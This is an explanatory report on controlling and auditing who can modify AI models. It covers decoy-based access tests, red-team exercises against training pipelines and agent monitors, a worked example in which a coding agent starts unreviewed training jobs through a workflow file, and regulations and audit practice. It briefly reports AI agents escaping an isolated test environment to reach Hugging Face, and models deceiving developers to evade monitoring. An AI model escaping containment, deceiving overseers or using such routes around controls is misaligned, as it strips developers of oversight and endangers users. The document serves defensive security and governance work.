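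A test looks like an attack in the logs. The tester therefore needs written permission from someone with the authority to give it. The permission should list the systems, accounts and dates covered, and name a person who can stop the test. The cloud provider may also have its own rules on testing. If the company wants to know whether its alerts work, the staff who receive them shouldn't know the date, but one senior person in security should, so that they can keep staff from shutting down the cluster or calling the police.

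The decoy is a small model with no users and no secrets. If it sits in a separate test environment, a mistake can't hurt the real model, but the tester would be checking that environment's permissions, which may differ from the real ones. For a simple attempt to add a file, the decoy is better placed in the real checkpoint store, in a folder with the same rules as the others. The servers that answer users must be unable to load the decoy.

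Testing attempts to poison or sabotage training is much riskier, because an attack on a real run could corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend dedicated test systems with isolated chips, a replica of the training pipeline and representative checkpoints, though they aren't sure whether this is realistic enough.

Isolation needs testing before anyone relies on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to be separate from OpenAI's internal systems and the internet. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents began communicating through a shared internal service. They eventually reached a machine with internet access. OpenAI says that its security team noticed the activity and that Hugging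 Face's team detected and stopped it on Hugging Face's side.

A company should first try to reach the outside world from the test environment, and should treat every service the environment shares with the rest of the company as a possible way out. This matters most when an AI agent runs the tests, because it may try things nobody on the team had thought of.

Afterwards, the tester deletes the accounts, keys, schedules and files that the test created, and someone else checks that they are gone. The log entries stay, and each should carry the test's reference number so that whoever reconciles the logs can match it to the written permission. An attacker could use the list of successful routes until the company has closed them, so only the people fixing them should have it.

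### Independent red teams

A red team is a group that plays the attacker. It gets a goal, such as putting an altered checkpoint into the registry, and looks for any route within the agreed limits. It can combine weaknesses that testers working through a table would check one cell at a time. For example, it might use one engineer's account to propose a change and then persuade a colleague to approve it.

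Red-teaming takes weeks of skilled work, and it teaches outsiders where the company is weak. Those outsiders can be targets themselves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A red team also produces less tidy evidence than a table, because if it gets in by one route early on, it may never try the others.

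Banerjee and Aarne propose that the United States government run such exercises at AI developers, with each exercise split into two parts. Teams from intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, clusters and pipelines. Specialist companies would start with that access and try to sabotage or subvert a model. The work is split because people skilled at breaking into networks usually don't know how to poison a model, and those who do may lack a spy agency's skill at getting in.

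The specialists would begin with every advantage, including full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one to find the least protection with which defenders can still detect and block the attack. This design is sensible because a single exercise shows only whether the attack succeeded. But because the exercise is split between two teams, nobody tests whether the first team gains enough access for the second team's work, or whether anyone would notice in between.

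Banerjee and Aarne are also uncertain how to test poisoning in pretraining. Testers cannot tell whether the attack worked until all the later training is finished, because the planted behaviour has to survive it. If the behaviour does survive, the developer may have to repeat an extremely expensive training run.

### What companies have published

Few tests of this kind are public. Delaney and colleagues note that companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), since a detailed account would help an attacker. That is a good reason to leave out the details, but without any published results, outsiders can't tell whether a company tested its controls and passed or never tested them.

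The nearest published examples from AI developers in 2026 are about monitoring AI agents. In March, a METR employee finished a three-week exercise attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for agent monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's system for detecting misaligned behaviour and also found a number of new vulnerabilities.

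Neither exercise was designed to test whether an employee could retrain a model without approval. But at each company, one or two outsiders found problems in only three weeks that the company's own staff had apparently missed. Controls on retraining involve more systems and more people, so it would be surprising if they had no such problems.

Unit 42's work on Vertex AI, a machine-learning platform, comes closer because Unit 42 ran real jobs and a real agent to see what the accounts behind them could do. A company could test its own platform the same way.

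Delaney and colleagues describe what a useful report would contain. Penetration tests should include insiders who have help from a foreign state. Tests of AI agents should give the agent the same access it has in normal use, and if another AI model monitors it, the company should report how much known bad behaviour the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. They add that a breach should lower confidence in any security measure that had looked adequate only on paper. Likewise, a company whose test finds one wrong cell has less reason to trust the cells it checked only on a settings page.

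### Two cells that should have refused

The simulator denies every request it can evaluate from the invented developer's 33 forbidden cells, and the settings pages show the rest as blocked. The live systems also refuse every request the tester makes directly. However, attempts through other programs succeed for two cells, so only 31 of the 33 are actually blocked.

| Cell (invented developer) | On paper | Direct attempt | Through another program |
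|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding agent, job scheduler | Refuses | Refuses | Starts a job |
| Cluster administrator, checkpoint store | Refuses | Refuses | Adds a checkpoint |

The coding agent is allowed to propose changes to the training code but has no permissions on the scheduler. During the test, it edits a workflow file, which lists what the code host runs automatically. The code host runs the edited file before anyone has reviewed it, using a key that can start training jobs. The scheduler checks each job for an approval, but it relies on a "reviewed" label that the code host attaches to every job it submits. The decoy job therefore runs code that no person has read.

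The five cluster administrators can start a program under the training pipeline's identity, and the store accepts a new checkpoint from it as if it came from the pipeline. The log records only the pipeline's name, the "started by" field is empty, and no alert goes out. The administrators can't replace an existing checkpoint, because the pipeline's role only allows adding files, and they can't promote the new one alone. But the new checkpoint is stored among hundreds of genuine ones, and two honest approvers might release it if it passed its tests.

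Nine people can change the model on their own, as can anyone who can instruct the agent. The developer had believed that only the four holders of emergency access could do so, through the checkpoint store. The count excludes researchers, who can start jobs alone, because their jobs run only approved code on approved data.

Neither the agent nor the administrators held the permission in question, so removing a permission wouldn't fix either failure. To block the agent, the developer restricts the key that starts jobs to workflow files on the locked main branch and has the scheduler look up the review of the exact code version instead of relying on the label.

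Administrators' access is harder to restrict because somebody has to maintain the machines. The developer moves the pipeline's account into its own section of the cluster, as Kubernetes recommends for programs that need different levels of trust. Starting a program there, issuing a token for the account or impersonating it now requires a second person. Administrators can log in only to machines that have no training job running, so they won't find the pipeline's credentials there. The developer empties the superuser group and puts its one remaining credential under emergency access, with the same four holders. The registry stops accepting any checkpoint that doesn't match an approved job.

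The tester then repeats the attempts. The agent's edited file is now held for review, while a researcher's reviewed workflow still starts a job, so the fix hasn't blocked approved work. The cluster administrator's attempt succeeds again because the tester used a token issued before the change, and the tighter rules apply only to new tokens. The developer cancels every existing token for the pipeline's account. On the third try, the store blocks the attempt, the log records the administrator's name and the security team gets an alert.

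All 33 cells now show a refusal, and the number of people who can act alone is back to four. The developer adds both indirect attempts to its nightly script. It also starts checking who could act through its other service accounts, because both failures came from somebody using a program's access, and the test had covered only the routes the tester thought of.

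## What laws and standards require, and what an outside auditor can confirm

The invented developer has evidence that only four people can change its model on their own, but it ran all the tests itself. A customer or regulator may reasonably want independent confirmation. Laws can require companies to control changes to their models, and an outside auditor can check whether they do.

Most of the relevant laws and standards cover theft more fully than modification, perhaps because concern about modification is newer. In *Security*, a talk about the SL5 project, Thiergart (2025) described sabotage of training data and models as a threat that had only recently entered the discussion.

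### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has the clearest wording on modification. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (quoted from the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). This includes both tampering and theft, whether by employees or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably means unpublished weights, in which case the rule also protects a model that the public can use only through the company's servers.

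This duty applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a company with 300 staff may well be exempt. Companies that are covered must follow the framework they publish, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for it. In principle, a company could comply by publishing and following a rule that lets any engineer edit the weights after telling a manager.

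The duty to report incidents is narrower still. A developer has 15 days to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill uses the same definition. If an engineer plants a backdoor and colleagues find it before anyone is hurt, the company doesn't have to report it under this clause.

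The law's reporting requirements are stricter for AI models than for people. A developer must report when its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if this causes no injury. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So the same backdoor might be reportable if an AI agent planted it but not if an employee did.

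Both clauses on modification also cover only weights, so they would not have applied to the changes to Grok's system prompt and do not apply to someone who deletes questions from a safety test.

New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues, so it probably has the same gaps. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

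SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it doesn't require an independent audit. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without outside verification the law "risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases", and notes that legislators in Illinois and Michigan have introduced bills that require audits. ARI was campaigning against SB 53 as a national model, but its argument is strong where access is concerned. Outsiders can sometimes notice when a chatbot behaves badly, as they did with Grok, but they can't see a checkpoint that somebody saved without approval.

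### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and the systems built from them through separate mechanisms, as RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Article 15 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, education and migration control. It requires these systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*).

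Article 15 is broader than SB 53 because it covers a system's "outputs", which someone can alter through the prompt without touching the weights. But "third parties" most naturally means outsiders, so a company could argue that the rule doesn't cover an employee with a valid account. Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. That requirement could apply to automatic retraining even if nobody is attacking the system.

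Article 15 is binding law, but companies don't have to comply yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model is responsible for the product's compliance but may struggle to get the technical information it needs. For example, a firm that sells recruitment software can list everyone who can edit its own prompts, but it relies on the model's developer to tell it which of the developer's staff can change the weights.

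The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most detailed text for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement of the underlying rules, which can include demands for information and recalls of models, was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

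The Code's security commitment lists unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft as the dangers, but not modification. Several measures in its appendix still help protect against modification.

| What the Code asks of signatories | Why it helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise only the software and people that need access to unreleased weights, and check this at least every six months | Covers programs as well as people | People who reach the weights through code they write |
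| Keep a register of every device and location that stores weights | Shows where someone could swap a file | Prompts, tests and other write points |
| Check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who have, or might get, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage this access | Includes the administrators of accounts | People who can change only data, tests or prompts |
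| Check training data for signs of tampering | Directly addresses sabotage | Filters, graders and reward models |

Six months is a long time between access checks, because an engineer who changes teams the day after one could keep her old access until the next. The Code does better on insider threats, which it defines broadly enough to include senior management and AI models. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if they justify the choice to the EU's AI Office.

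The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead, but much less sense for modification, because a backdoor in a weaker model can harm its users just as badly. The invented developer might well qualify for this exemption.

Outside its security commitment, the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office each model's system prompt as part of a report on the model. If they deliberately change the model in a way that calls for a new report, they must finish the report before releasing the change. The AI Office therefore has a reference copy of the prompt, but this would reveal an unauthorised edit only if somebody compared it with the live version.

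### Guidance from NIST and the UK

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a series of documents called overlays. An outline it published in January extends least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines" (NIST, 2026). The outline suggests giving training pipelines, serving systems and monitoring agents their own identities, and limiting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. An organisation that followed this advice would avoid the kind of broad default account that Unit 42 found on Vertex AI.

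The outline also states that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It calls for organisations to include data pipelines and model configuration files in their baseline, the approved set-up against which they compare later changes. This comes closer to a full list of write points than either SB 53 or the EU's Code.

But the outline concerns predictive AI, and its two examples are software that forecasts when machines will break down and software that screens job applicants. NIST intends to publish overlays for generative AI, AI developers and AI agents later. It planned to issue the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. On that timetable, developers of language models still have no final overlay, and organisations can choose whether and how to apply the finished ones.

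The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, and the government describes it as a step towards a global standard. Under its most relevant provision, developers should give AI systems that interact with other systems only the permissions they need to function, and should assess the risks of each permission (AGORA, *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*). A coding agent that could start training jobs without needing to would not comply.

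### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs six kinds of evidence to determine who can change a model. Each kind can be misleading, as the fictional developer's own records show.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| List of identities | Which people and programs can make a change | The official list for the checkpoint store had 12 people on it when 86 could change the model |
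| Proof that the list is complete | Whether a separate source agrees with it | Both sources may miss the same accounts |
| Role table | What the company intends | Cluster administrators could add a checkpoint although the table gave them no access |
| Reconciliation | Whether each logged change had an approval | It can't include changes that the system never logged, and the approver may not have read the request |
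| Test results | Which forbidden attempts the system refused | They cover only the routes that somebody tried, and the company may hand over only the final, successful round |
| Exceptions | Who may bypass the rules, and until when | A short list may mean that few exceptions exist or that nobody records them |

Proof that the list is complete is the most important evidence, and probably the evidence companies are least prepared to provide. If the list is incomplete, even a careful auditor will miss the permissions of the people or systems left off it. Asking the company to confirm the list doesn't help much, because the person who maintained the list of 12 would have confirmed it in good faith.

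The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describes a better method, though it covers models instead of people. The auditor gets an inventory of every model the company developed or changed during the period and compares it with training job logs and deployment systems. This would have exposed the old retraining schedule at the invented developer, because the scheduler had a record of the job but the registry had no entry for the classifier it produced.

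An auditor can check identities in the same way. If she picks 50 of the identities in a month's change logs at random and finds 45 on the company's list, the list contains roughly 90% of the identities that made changes that month. It may contain a much smaller share of those that could have made changes but didn't, because unused accounts don't appear in the logs. To test whether the list covers unused accounts, she can have an administrator give a test account indirect write access to a decoy model, for example through a group inside another group. If the company's next export leaves out the test account, it has probably left out real ones too.

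The auditor should also ask for failed tests. A company that reports 31 refusals in 33 tests, two repairs and a successful retest has shown that its tests can find faults. A report of 33 refusals out of 33 looks better but doesn't show this. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly tells auditors to trace whether the company fixed past findings and whether independent auditors verified the fixes.

### Documents, samples and direct access

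The cheapest audit is a document review, in which the auditor reads the company's policies, role table and past reports, and interviews the people responsible. This can show that a company has no approval rule, or has not updated its rule for three years. But the invented developer could have passed such a review with its original list of 12 people.

For the same reason, auditors need to check what other auditors' certificates cover. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends obtaining any that exist, including reports under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. It also tells auditors to confirm that the audit covered the training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. A company could hold a valid certificate for its customer website and billing system even if no outsider has ever examined its training cluster.

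In a sample-based audit, the auditor picks particular changes and asks for the records behind them. This tests whether people follow the policy. It works well for common failures but can easily miss rare ones, such as the write by the old schedule. The company also usually retrieves the records itself, which gives it a chance to tidy them up.

An auditor with direct access queries the live systems and chooses what to look at. She can export the permissions herself, match every write to an approval and try forbidden changes on a decoy. Only this kind of audit is likely to uncover the problems the invented developer found in its own tests, such as administrators using the pipeline's identity.

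Direct access costs more, however, and adds another identity to the list. A read-only account that expires when the audit ends limits the danger, but the auditor can't use it to attempt changes. Alternatively, an employee can run the auditor's queries while she watches. She then has no account that someone could steal, but an uncooperative employee could query an out-of-date copy. She can guard against this by asking another employee to make a harmless change during the session and checking that it appears in the results.

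Developers may not agree to this much access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly need to use a model, but an auditor of permissions needs to see how the company runs its systems, and the company may guard that information even more closely.

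Charnock and colleagues also complain that the EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a model's risks, but gives no such figure for security reviews. It calls for regular outside reviews to validate a company's security "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a confident security team could argue that it needs no outside review.

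The Code is stricter about independence. An independent outsider must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Read literally, this would rule out an auditing firm that relies on the developer for much of its income.

Auditors may also find that the company didn't keep the records they need. Signatories have to keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, but they aren't explicitly required to keep the log of who could edit those evaluations. An auditor in 2030 might have a complete test report from 2026 but no way to tell whether somebody had removed half the questions.

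### What developers disclose about internal access

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about who can change them. Delaney and colleagues collect some relevant details from Anthropic's 2026 documents. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, shows that an early version was available inside the company from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. It also confirms that "helpful only" versions without safeguards existed alongside the standard model during training. An insider could therefore try to replace the standard model with one of these versions without training anything.

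Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes how the company deliberately trained misaligned models to check whether its monitoring would catch them. It also says that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". These disclosures are unusually frank and more useful to an outsider than a general promise of strict access controls, but they don't show how many people can modify a model.

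Delaney and colleagues propose a template for reporting on internal use, which would fill part of this gap. Companies would report how many people are in each tier of access, how many can use versions with weaker safeguards, what prevents unauthorised modification, and which sensitive operations need several people's authorisation. For AI agents, they would report whether a model can edit code, how much of its code reaches production systems without human review, and whether it can increase its own access. A company that left something out would have to explain why, and each report would include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions.

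The tiers are the weak point. They cover querying, fine-tuning and access to weights, but none clearly includes people who can alter a checkpoint by merging code. Before it redesigned its roles, the invented developer could have reported in good faith that 12 people had access to its weights, without counting the 40 engineers who could change a checkpoint this way. It would be better to ask how many people can change the model, by any route, without anyone else's agreement.

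The template also treats an updated system prompt as a minor change. Such a change does not require a new report on its own, though the next quarterly report may mention it. This is sensible for routine edits, but the edits to Grok's prompt would have looked just as minor on a form.

Outsiders can check very little of what companies report. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, which should discourage lies. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the list of 12 might well qualify.

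Regulators receive more information than the public. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office receives each model report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The report includes the company's security measures and any available outside reviews of them. The public gets at most a summary. In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the value of such reports depends on regulators' capacity to assess them.

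Companies have good reason to keep some of this information confidential. Delaney and colleagues recommend that they send regulators information about insider threats in a separate annex, because details of vetting, monitoring and access rules could show a malicious insider how to get around them. Foreign intelligence services could also use a published list of the people who can change a model to decide whom to recruit or blackmail.

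The case for keeping totals and results secret is much weaker. Insiders already know a good deal about their company's controls, so secrecy about totals mainly withholds information from outsiders. ARI quotes a warning from the history of the tobacco industry that companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available, and that independent checks are needed to validate their claims. SB 53 already offers a reasonable compromise. A company may redact sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

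The invented developer could publish a short statement without revealing a way into its systems. It would report that four people can each change the model on their own, that one of a month's 1,240 checkpoint writes was unauthorised, and that two of the 33 kinds of change its roles forbid succeeded before repairs. An attacker would learn that there are four people worth finding, but not who they are. The statement should also name the auditor who checked these figures and describe the access she had.
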